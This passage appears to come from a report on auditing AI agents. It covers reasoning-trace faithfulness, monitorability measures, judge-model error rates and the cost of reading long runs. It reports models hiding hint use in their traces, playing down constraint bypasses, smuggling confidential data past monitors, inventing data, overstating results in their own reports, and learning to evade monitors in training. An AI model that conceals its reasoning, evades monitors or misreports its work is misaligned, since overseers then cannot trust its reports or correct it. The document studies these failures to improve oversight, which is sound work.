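The experiment used small language models as readers, not people. The two main ones, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, had not been explicitly trained to write out their reasoning. A refrigeration engineer might easily fill a gap in a trace that Llama-3.2-1B can't, but might give up on a trace that repeats itself for ten pages. The researchers also measured transfer utility only on problems that all the large models had answered correctly, whereas an auditor mostly wants to follow the traces that go wrong. They found that weak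 models could more easily verify traces with higher transfer utility in mathematics and logic, but the effect was smaller where the reasoning depended on facts.

A trace can also become hard to read because its language changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that researchers have seen leading reasoning models drift away from standard English and use words in ways people find unnatural. When OpenAI published extracts from the traces of some misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the originals, and an auditor who relies on such interpretations has to trust whoever produced them.

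Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score for each new model. A language model would rate traces from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), based on whether someone who speaks the user's language could follow the reasoning without help. The developer would first check the language model's ratings against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports a similar score. The score is designed to measure only readability, so the clear price comparison that left out the advertisement could get a 4.

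### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing a long trace, although the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide its real reasoning in innocent-looking details, such as word choice or word order.

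Researchers usually test for the first problem with hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. The test gives

$$\text{rate of disclosure}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the trace admits using the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

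Suppose a model changes its answer on 30 out of 100 questions when given a hint, and its reasoning trace mentions using the hint on 12 of those 30. Its disclosure rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because the hint didn't visibly change the answer. Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance, since models often answer the same question differently when asked twice.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, the title of a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, sums up the problem. A model can use a hint and then write a trace that reads as though it worked out the answer independently. For a method audit, such a trace is worse than one with an obvious gap, because the reader has no reason to look further.

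More recent models still do this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's flagship model on a set of health questions called Patient Opinion. Adding a piece of information to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of it, which made the influence hard to detect. But Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would therefore have seemed more open than Sol to someone who read only the answers, and less open to someone who read only the traces.

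The trend may differ between developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's own audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones. These figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests.

Tests with hints can't detect the other two problems. To find out whether a model uses what it writes, researchers alter or remove part of the trace and see whether performance suffers. To look for hidden content, they reword the trace while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was helping it in a way that a reader couldn't see. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report results from all three kinds of test, and found that no leading developer does.

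Li and colleagues examined the model's internal activity instead. They asked DeepSeek-14B to check 200 pieces of code for security flaws, and found a pattern of activity associated with the step in the trace where the model identifies a vulnerability. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests that the step described in the trace influenced the verdict, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.051). The distributor couldn't run this test on most commercial models because it requires access to their internals.

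Even good evidence that a trace is faithful wouldn't show that a monitor can use it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge whether DeepSeek-14B's analysis of code was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the trace, DeepSeek-14B's answer and the correct answer. It was right 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the analysis claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The functions involved all stop at the first null character, but the jury missed this technical mistake even though nothing was hidden from it.

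### What monitors can detect

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed the tests that OpenAI now uses to measure monitorability directly. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, has to answer a question about what the first one did. The questions are of three kinds:

- Did a change in the task, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, for example which theorem did it use?
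- Does the result have a certain property, such as code that cheats its tests?

OpenAI summarises the monitor's performance with a measure called g-mean². The g-mean is the geometric mean of the share of positive cases the monitor catches and the share of negative cases it correctly clears. Squaring it gives their product. In terms of the false-acceptance rate $m$ and the false-rejection rate $r$, this is

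$$\text{g-mean}^2=(1-m)(1-r)$$

A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or flags nothing. In the first invented comparison of the two checks, the method audit would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the forecast 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. But the score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are or how much harm they do, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a lower verification burden.

For Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what it could see:

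| What the monitor could see | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| The reasoning trace but not the actions | Lower at most trace lengths |
| The actions and outputs but not the trace | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

OpenAI calls the drop in trace monitorability "substantial". Most of it comes from Astra writing shorter traces, sometimes almost empty, that omit or play down the evidence a monitor needs. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol narrows when both write long traces, but it remains in some cases. In some coding tasks that couldn't be done honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

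The improvement in the middle row is less encouraging than it looks. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document, and Astra scored better because it hid them in more conspicuous places. Several other gains came from the monitor misreading GPT-5.6 Sol rather than from Astra's actions being clearer.

Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated its time horizon for mathematics with no written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves much more room for the hidden thinking between steps that Byrnes worried about. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that trace monitoring of Anthropic's model likewise misses reasoning that never appears in the text.

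Astra's design could also reduce the need for written reasoning. Press reports suggest that it uses a *looped transformer*, an architecture that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps.

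Traces are still useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Davies and Bearman also report OpenAI's statement that trace monitoring would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running. But monitors can fail under adversarial testing, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the trace.

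OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. This is a reasonable argument for releasing it if the tests are reliable, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know why the agent took a particular step.

The public knows about the decline because OpenAI reported it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish monitorability results, along with their methods and limitations, when they release a model (TNW, 2026). Davies and Bearman checked how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully disclosed how much access to the trace improves monitoring, but gave only partial information on legibility, faithfulness, how often monitors catch harmful behaviour, and outside access to traces and model designs.

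Google DeepMind described its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, but said the traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic has also raised concerns about its most powerful models. All three companies report that monitoring is getting harder in some respect, but their tests differ too much to show whose models are easiest to audit.

### The agent's own report

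A manager may skip both the trace and the log and read only the agent's report. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) tests how far such reports can be trusted when something goes wrong partway through a job. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, which has strict rules about what an engineer may calculate next. For instance, if a measuring instrument turns out to be too unreliable, the engineer shouldn't go on to analyse the measurements.

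The researchers made paired versions of many decisions. In one version the data passed a check, so the agent could continue, and in the other the data failed the same check, so the agent had to stop or take a different route. Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they could continue, but only 19% when they couldn't. In 174 of the mistakes, the agent had recorded the failed check before it ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

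These figures count every forbidden calculation as a mistake, even if the agent then ignored the result. To find out what readers would have learned, certified quality-control experts examined a sample of reports from 11 of the models without knowing which model had written them. In 17 of the 32 cases they examined where the agent had taken a wrong route, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence didn't support. In the other 15, the agent left the invalid result out of its report or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

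Adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that agents relied on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with an interval of 31% to 61%. Agents also claimed too much in their reports at 30% of the sampled points where the agent was right to continue.

The record of calculations and the report lead to different verdicts on the same work. In the audited sample of points where the agent should have stopped, agents were right 17% of the time judging by their calculations and 50% judging by their reports. Which figure matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If the energy agent uses a broken thermometer to calculate how long the fish will stay frozen, then discards the result, the distributor loses only computing time. A developer who wants to know whether the agent stops when a check fails should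 still count that calculation as a failure.

The agents in this test wrote the record of calculations themselves. The test environment kept a separate log of the data they requested, and the scoring program checked their numbers, but an agent might still have escaped a penalty by leaving a calculation out of the record. An auditor would do better with a log that the agent can't edit.

### Who can read the raw trace

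An auditor's choice among these checks depends on what the developer lets her see. Anyone can read the full traces of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because outside users see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

A summary is quicker to read, but Li and colleagues warn that it may leave out hesitation, changes of direction and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the energy agent wrote, "I can't tell whether the backup cooling works, so I'll assume it does," a summary might read, "Checked the cooling system and continued." The reviewer would miss the one sentence in the trace that should have made her stop. Because a faithful trace can have a misleading summary, research on raw traces provides little evidence about how well she can audit an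 agent from summaries.

Developers have reasons to keep raw traces private. Competitors could train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access only for qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. METR has already studied several developers' internal models with access to their raw traces, and Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access when a particular safety question justifies it.

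Limited access can affect what even professional evaluators find out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine Astra and could see its reasoning traces on two of them. It found that Astra often wrote in its traces that it was being tested. But Apollo had no access to the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious comparison, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

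The distributor's reviewer has even less to work with than OpenAI's own monitors, which read Astra's full traces. She will probably have only a summary, the action log and the final report. The developer may therefore be able to audit an AI's method when the customer who has to approve the plan cannot.

### What actions alone can establish

A reviewer can do much of a method audit without the reasoning trace. The action log shows whether the agent kept a copy of the old control software, how long it tested the new program, and whether it signed a contract longer than the two years the firm allows. These checks test only whether the steps met the requirements, so the agent's reasons don't affect the results. The reviewer can also tell from the order of events whether the agent already had a failed test result when it went ahead.

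OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without the trace. It thinks subtler misbehaviour is harder to catch this way, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest mistake. If the agent's energy forecast is 15% too high, the log may show that it used the wrong tariff, but not whether it knew the tariff was wrong. Whether it knew may not matter for deciding whether to approve this plan, since the wrong forecast does the same damage either way, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to use the agent again.

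An auditor can still learn something about an agent's reasons by changing the conditions and watching what it does. To find out whether an advertisement influenced the choice of supplier, the auditor could run the agent 20 times with the advertisement on the page and 20 times without it. If the agent picks the advertised supplier 18 times in the first set and 8 times in the second, the advertisement very probably mattered, whatever the agent wrote in its trace. The hint experiments use the same comparison to establish what a faithful trace should have mentioned.

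*DMAIC-Bench* contains an example of two models that seem to have made similar mistakes for different reasons. The standard instructions didn't mention that an agent could finish a task by stopping for a good reason. When Peng and colleagues added this, Astra's share of correct decisions at the points where it should have stopped or changed course rose from 23% to 79%, so its earlier mistakes seem to have had a lot to do with what it treated as finishing the task. Its share of correct decisions when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% on stopping or changing course, so its mistakes must have had some other cause. Before the change, the two models' action logs would have looked much alike.

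This kind of test requires many runs in a setting where they won't cause harm. The reviewer could compare suppliers forty times in a simulation, but she couldn't replace the cold store's control software forty times to find out how the agent was reasoning.

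## How often evaluators misjudge a trajectory

A complete and accurate record of a run is useful only to someone who can judge it correctly. The distributor could give the record to a person, a program that applies fixed rules, or a *judge model*, which is a language model that evaluates another model's work. All three make mistakes, and how often they do depends on the question. An evaluator may be fairly good at telling whether the agent did what the firm asked, but almost useless at telling whether it did any harm along the way or where it went wrong.

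Most of the measurements come from finished runs, so they may understate how often the same evaluators would misjudge a plan.

### Precision, recall and rare faults

Studies of evaluators often report precision and recall instead of false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. When an evaluator looks for successful runs, its *recall* is the share of successful runs that it passes, which is $1-r$. Its *precision* is the share of the runs it passes that succeeded.

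When it looks for harmful runs, recall is the share of harmful runs that it catches, which is $1-m$, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. In general, if a share $q$ of all runs have the feature in question, and the evaluator flags a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\,h}{q\,h+(1-q)\,f}$$

Precision depends on how common the feature is, as well as on how good the evaluator is. In the invented example, the distributor's reviewer catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 2% of plans are bad, then out of 1,000 plans she rejects 16 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 good ones, so only 14% of her rejections are correct. If half the plans were bad, then with the same error rates she would reject 400 bad ones and 50 good ones, and 89% of her rejections would be correct.

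So low precision on a rare fault doesn't by itself show that an evaluator is poor. It helps to compare it with the precision of rejecting plans at random, which is 2% in the first case.

### Whether the run succeeded

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs in which four models did tasks on websites, such as shopping, posting on a forum or updating office records. Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded for each run whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. The paper treated the experts' answers as correct and compared other evaluators with them.

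The table shows the results for success. The last column is an estimate that assumes 30% of runs succeeded, which is close to what the experts found in the three largest groups of tasks.

| Evaluator | Precision | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs passed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules supplied with the tasks | 83.8% | 44.1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 16.9% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 64.3% | 10.2% | 21% |

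GPT-4o had the highest precision of any judge model in the main comparison, but about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The fixed rules had higher precision, but they rejected nearly half of the successful runs, often for trivial reasons. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that named the right park.

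Judge models often erred by accepting the agent's account of what it had done. A user asked one agent to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the requested item, and the judge accepted that. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal. It put the right box in the cart and stopped, and the judge described the cereal as purchased. An inaccurate reasoning trace was worse for these judges than no trace, because they relied on it instead of evidence of what had happened.

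Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, looked for wrongly rejected runs in a newer set of results. GPT-5.5 attempted 165 web tasks under each of four settings, and the automatic check passed 192 of the 660 runs. Human reviewers examined the 468 rejected runs and found that 47 had succeeded. If the reviewers found all such runs, the check had rejected at least 19.7% of the successful ones.

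The reviewers did not re-examine the 192 runs that had passed, so the audit gives no false-acceptance rate, and its corrections could only raise the agent's score. AgentRewardBench found that 21% of the WebArena runs that fixed rules had marked as successes were failures. The audited tasks are a subset of WebArena, and at that rate about 40 of the 192 passes would be wrong, which would almost cancel out the 47 recovered successes. This is only a rough estimate, because the agents and the selection of tasks differ.

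Judge models have improved since 2025, but agents' runs have also become longer. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on desktop work that typically takes about 120 steps across two applications. Professional annotators, rather than agents, recorded themselves doing the tasks. Each task had a near-twin that differed in one requirement that mattered. Pairing a recording with its twin's instruction produced a run that looked competent but did the wrong job. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed someone carefully drawing, colouring and exporting a pentagon.

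After review, the benchmark had 523 good runs and 850 bad ones. The results below are from a harder subset of 528 runs. They count a judge's failure to give a usable answer as a mistake.

| Judge | How it read the record | Bad runs not rejected | Good runs not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Looked up parts with tools | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Looked up parts with tools | 24.6% | 23.3% |
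| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 19.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 38.5% | 6.2% |

A firm that mainly wants to avoid accepting bad runs would choose GPT-5.5 with tools, while one that mainly wants to avoid rejecting good runs might choose Qwen. This difference is hard to see in the average of the two error rates, which is 19% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Qwen. Tools helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen less accurate overall.

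The researchers selected this subset because three other judge models often misjudged its runs, so these error rates don't estimate how often the judges would be wrong about an ordinary agent. On the remaining, easier runs, GPT-5.5 with tools had an average error rate of only 7.4%. The bad runs are also all near misses by competent people, whereas real agents often fail in more obvious ways, such as getting stuck in a loop.

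As a control, the researchers withheld the instruction from the judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, which then called 246 of 251 matched runs and all 273 mismatched runs successful. (Their text gives 98.9% for both groups, which differs slightly from these counts.) The mismatched runs therefore looked as finished as the matched ones, and the judge could only tell them apart by comparing them with the instruction. For the distributor's reviewer, a tidy, professional-looking run is thus poor evidence that the agent did the right job. If the firm never wrote down that it wanted to keep the old control software, she can't expect a judge model to notice its removal.

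In another control, the judge had the instruction but saw only the last screenshot. Its accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. This is some evidence for method audits, because seeing how the run ended could not replace reading it. But a single screenshot is a weak measure of an outcome. It might not show whether a file was saved in the right place or a message went to the right people, and someone who could check the files and messages directly would do much better.

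### Whether it caused side effects

Judging side effects matters more to the proposal to restrict agents to known methods, because side effects made forecasting seem to take a lot of work. Side effects are also much harder for judge models to assess.

In AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o mini judged runs from the agent's steps and a text description of the final web page. It flagged 70.8% of the runs that experts had marked for side effects, but only 7.2% of the runs it flagged were ones the experts had marked. Flagging runs at random would have given about 6.5%, since the published recall figures imply that experts marked about 72 of the 1,106 runs in the test set. GPT-4o mini also flagged about 64% of the runs without side effects. When it received a screenshot instead of the text description, it flagged about 32% of the runs with side effects and 31% of those without.

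The rarity of side effects explains only part of this low precision. If 6.5% of runs had side effects, a judge that caught 90% of those runs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would have a precision of about 38%. Most of its flags would be wrong, but its precision would still be well above 7%. GPT-4o mini's precision was that low because it could hardly tell runs with side effects from runs without them.

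GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the question was also vague. The experts marked unnecessary actions that *could* lead to unintended side effects. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to imagine an action's possible effects, so it is a test of consequences. An evaluator checking for success can often just compare the run with the instruction.

Newer models still have trouble recognizing bad side effects. AgentHorizon uses this label for runs that achieve their goal but also do something nobody asked for, creating a cost, a risk or cleanup work. GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly labelled 24.1% of the 232 such runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 12.1%. For runs that failed at their main goal, the figures were 77.7% and 75.8%.

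These percentages understate how many harmful runs the judges stopped, because a judge could reject a run and give a different reason, but they do show that the judges seldom recognised a side effect as one. In one recording, somebody updated a project board correctly and then announced it in a Slack channel for the entire staff, though the instruction hadn't asked for this. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. The extra message was plain in the record, so the difficulty was seeing that it mattered.

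### Where the run went wrong

A reviewer who rejects a run will usually want to know which step to fix. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked 841 errors in 148 agent runs, an average of 5.7 per run. Models acting as evaluators then had to find the errors and name the type of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at the time, scored 11% on the measure that requires both the location and the type to be right.

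Scores have since risen a great deal, according to one company, Deepchecks. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5.4 as an evaluator. The system built at Deepchecks asks it about each step separately and then about the agent's conduct as a whole, while the other method gives it the entire run at once. The figures are shares of the errors that each evaluator reported.

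| Evaluator | Right location, web research | Right location, programming | Right location and type, web research | Right location and type, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole run at once | 29.2% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system | 82.3% | 86.0% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The model is the same in both rows, so how an audit is organised can matter more than which model carries it out. But Madvil and colleagues define these measures so that missed errors don't lower an evaluator's score. If a run contained six errors and the evaluator reported only one, correctly, it would score 100%. The scores are therefore closer to precision than recall.

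Random guessing also scores fairly well on the measure for location. Of the 1,987 logged steps in the benchmark, 575 contain at least one error, so a step picked at random would contain an error about 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 did about as well in a single reading of the web-research runs, although the share of faulty steps may differ between the two kinds of task.

Madvil and colleagues also show why checking each step isn't enough. An agent had to find airflow measurements for two products in a YouTube video, but invented them instead. Checking individual steps caught the invented numbers and a badly formed command, but missed that the agent had searched poorly and kept repeating failed attempts. Checking the whole run caught the invented numbers, the poor searching and the repeated attempts, but missed the badly formed command.

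Checking many steps also creates more chances for a false alarm. The Deepchecks system by default fails a run if any step fails. Suppose its checks wrongly fail 2% of good steps, and mistakes on different steps are independent. For a plan of $n$ good steps, the chance of a false rejection is

$$r_{\text{plan}}=1-0.98^{\,n}$$

An evaluator that is right about 98% of good steps, and rejects a plan if it flags any step, would reject about 55% of good forty-step plans like the distributor's. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial formatting slip shouldn't count against a whole run, and suggest weighting errors by severity. The evaluator would then have to judge how much each error matters, which often depends on its consequences.

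They also criticise TRAIL's human labels. In one run, an agent repeatedly sent a badly formed command to a tool for scrolling down a page. The labels place two of these errors at the step where the tool received the command, and later ones at the step where the model wrote it. An evaluator that always chose the step where the model wrote the command would be marked wrong on half of them. The error categories also overlap. One decision to skip a search was labelled both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". In other cases, an annotator's explanation contradicts the text it refers to.

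Deepchecks has an interest in disputing the labels, since its own system is among those judged wrong by them, but its examples are specific enough for others to check. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 runs. This shows that the labels aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out lapses like those in Deepchecks's examples.

Finding one decisive mistake may be easier than listing every error. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed web-research runs, averaging 73 messages each, and asked models to find the earliest decision that led to each failure. The best system identified the exact step in 44.9% of cases and a step within the range annotators considered acceptable in 58.7%. In that system, GPT-5.5 read each run three separate times, then decided between the readings. With a single reading, GPT-5.5 scored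 38.3% and 51.9%, respectively.

The models were told that every run had failed, so the test couldn't produce false acceptances or false rejections. It also excluded runs with several equally important mistakes. An auditor who first had to decide whether anything was wrong would face a harder task.

Since the location of an error is often debatable, Liang and colleagues tried a test that doesn't depend on labels. For each of 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6 on new questions, they went back to the step an auditor had blamed, added the auditor's advice and let the agent continue.

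| What the agent received | Failed runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| A fresh start with no advice | 9.4% |
| A general reminder to think carefully, at the step the best system blamed | 5.6% |
| Advice from a single reading | 4.2% |
| Advice from the best system | 17.4% |

Good audits clearly helped, but advice from a single reading did worse than starting again. Liang and colleagues think this is because an agent that resumes from the middle keeps its earlier flawed reasoning, so inaccurate advice makes it harder to escape its mistakes. They judged method audits by their results, and their findings suggest that a plausible diagnosis can lead to worse results than no diagnosis.

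### How reliable the human labels are

These studies mostly treat people's answers as the truth, which leaves open how often people are wrong. In AgentRewardBench, a second expert judged one agent's runs on one set of tasks and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases. If each expert makes mistakes independently at a rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

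Agreement of 89.3% then corresponds to an error rate of about 5.7% per expert. The true rate could be higher, because two experts who believe the same misleading claim will agree and both be wrong. The 89.3% covers only agreement about success, not about side effects, where the judge model did so badly.

Agreement can also look impressive when there isn't much to disagree about. If 95% of runs succeed, two people who pass everything without reading it will agree every time. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

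$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Liang and colleagues used it to check a judge model that graded the repairs their systems proposed. A repair passed only if it met every one of three to five requirements. An independent person graded 200 repairs without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 86 | 14 |
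| **Model rejects** | 21 | 79 |

The model and the human grader agreed on 165 of the 200 repairs, or 82.5%. With these totals, chance alone would produce agreement half the time, so kappa is (0.825 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.65. If the person was always right, the model passed 15% of the bad repairs and rejected 20% of the good ones. They agreed on 91.6% of individual requirements, but one disagreement could change the verdict on a whole repair. These figures come from a single human grader and cover short written repairs, not long runs.

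The preparation of AgentHorizon suggests that people also find it hard to confirm that a long run succeeded. Annotators recorded 850 demonstrations of tasks they had written themselves. Reviewers had unresolved concerns about 327 of them (38%), and the researchers dropped those as examples of success. Either the annotators often made mistakes in tasks they had designed, or reviewers often couldn't tell that the work was correct. Excluding the most doubtful demonstrations from the successes also made the test easier for the judges.

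None of these studies measures how accurately one reviewer with limited time judges a run when someone else knows the right answer. They also don't show whether AI help makes the reviewer more accurate. For SearchAuditor, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested likely mistakes to the annotators before they chose the labels. Each run had only one annotator, and there was no unaided group for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the suggestions made the annotators more or less accurate. The user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* are a reason for caution, since the better display had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

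AgentHorizon's method of swapping instructions could help fill this gap. A swapped run is wrong by construction, so identifying it as wrong doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Researchers could give the same runs to reviewers with and without AI help and count how many bad ones each group passed.

### Why an error rate may not carry over to another agent

Suppose the distributor has measured a judge model's mistakes on one agent and now wants to use it on another. It knows that the judge passed a share $m_0$ of the first agent's bad runs and rejected a share $r_0$ of its good ones. If the judge passes a share $v$ of the second agent's runs, a standard correction estimates the agent's true success rate as

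$$\hat\theta=\frac{v-m_0}{1-r_0-m_0}$$

This works if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both agents. But as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out, a judge sees runs, and different agents produce different kinds of run. If the judge's real error rates on the second agent are $m$ and $r$, and the agent's true success rate is $\theta$, then with enough data the estimate is off by

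$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{\theta\,(r_0-r)+(1-\theta)\,(m-m_0)}{1-r_0-m_0}$$

In an invented example, a judge evaluates two agents. The first works in short runs, and the judge passes 10% of its bad runs and rejects 10% of its good ones. The second succeeds half the time but takes many more steps, and the judge rejects 50% of its good runs because it doesn't track long runs reliably. The judge passes 30% of the second agent's runs overall. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives an estimated success rate of 25%, half the true rate. If the first agent succeeds 40% of the time, the corrected scores rank it above the second, even though it succeeds less often.

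Something like this seems to happen in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench that divided the runs into thirds by length. Three judges rejected 12% to 16% of the successful runs in the shortest third and 52% to 82% in the longest, which includes runs that hit the step limit. Length may not be the cause, since long runs may also involve harder tasks. Either way, a firm that tested its judge on short runs and then used it on long ones would be badly misled about how often it rejects successful runs.

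The judges' errors in AgentRewardBench also varied from agent to agent. On the WebArena tasks, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the Llama agent's success rate by about 5 percentage points and the Qwen agent's by about 19. It ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, but the experts put the GPT-4o agent 9 points ahead.

Ameur and colleagues tested the standard correction on four partly simulated agents. They used the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration runs, so those rates had no sampling error. In 250 repetitions, the correction never ranked the four agents correctly, and its estimate for one agent was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. When the researchers corrected the judge using human labels for a random sample of each agent's runs, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

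Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If the judge is right 90% of the time on one kind of run, the accuracy of a majority of three independent readings rises to 97%. If it is right only 40% of the time on another kind, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%. Voting can therefore widen the gap between two agents' error rates. Using several different judges may not help much either, because their mistakes tended to coincide in the earlier analysis.

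A judge's error rate on single runs can understate how often a firm accepts bad work, even if the firm keeps the same agent. Suppose the judge passes 10% of bad runs and the agent may try again after each rejection. If the verdicts are independent, an agent that produces ten bad runs has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, although the judge is as accurate on each run as before.

Training on the judge's verdicts could have a more lasting effect. Developers sometimes use a judge to pick out successful runs and then train an agent to imitate them. With the best judge in AgentRewardBench's main comparison, about three in ten of the selected runs would be failures that the judge had accepted, and the agent would learn from those too. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since it rewards whatever the judge approves. In *MONA*, ordinary training taught the simulated loan officer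 to pass on forbidden information in ways its monitor missed. After such training, an agent's remaining failures are likely to be ones that its judge accepts, and the false-acceptance rate that the firm measured beforehand will be too low.

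## What it costs to audit a long trajectory

An evaluator can only judge a run that a person or program has read. The reviewer spends four hours on the distributor's forty-step plan, but many agents now produce records that would take one person weeks or years to read.

### How much there is to read

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs of 2.5 billion tokens. The average run cost less than $2 and produced about 115,000 tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, that run takes six hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 65 years of full-time work. Some of the text may be repeated, since agents often resend the same material to a model at each call, but code and raw web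 pages are slower to read than prose. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

Those runs are short compared with some recent ones. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent used tools 554 times and started 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents. Reading them all at the same speed would take about 17 working weeks. Some evaluations use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task, as Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Even 100 million tokens would take more than two years to read.

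*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as a task requires more steps. A firm that checks only the result to avoid reading the record will therefore learn least about what happened in the longest runs, which take the most time to read.

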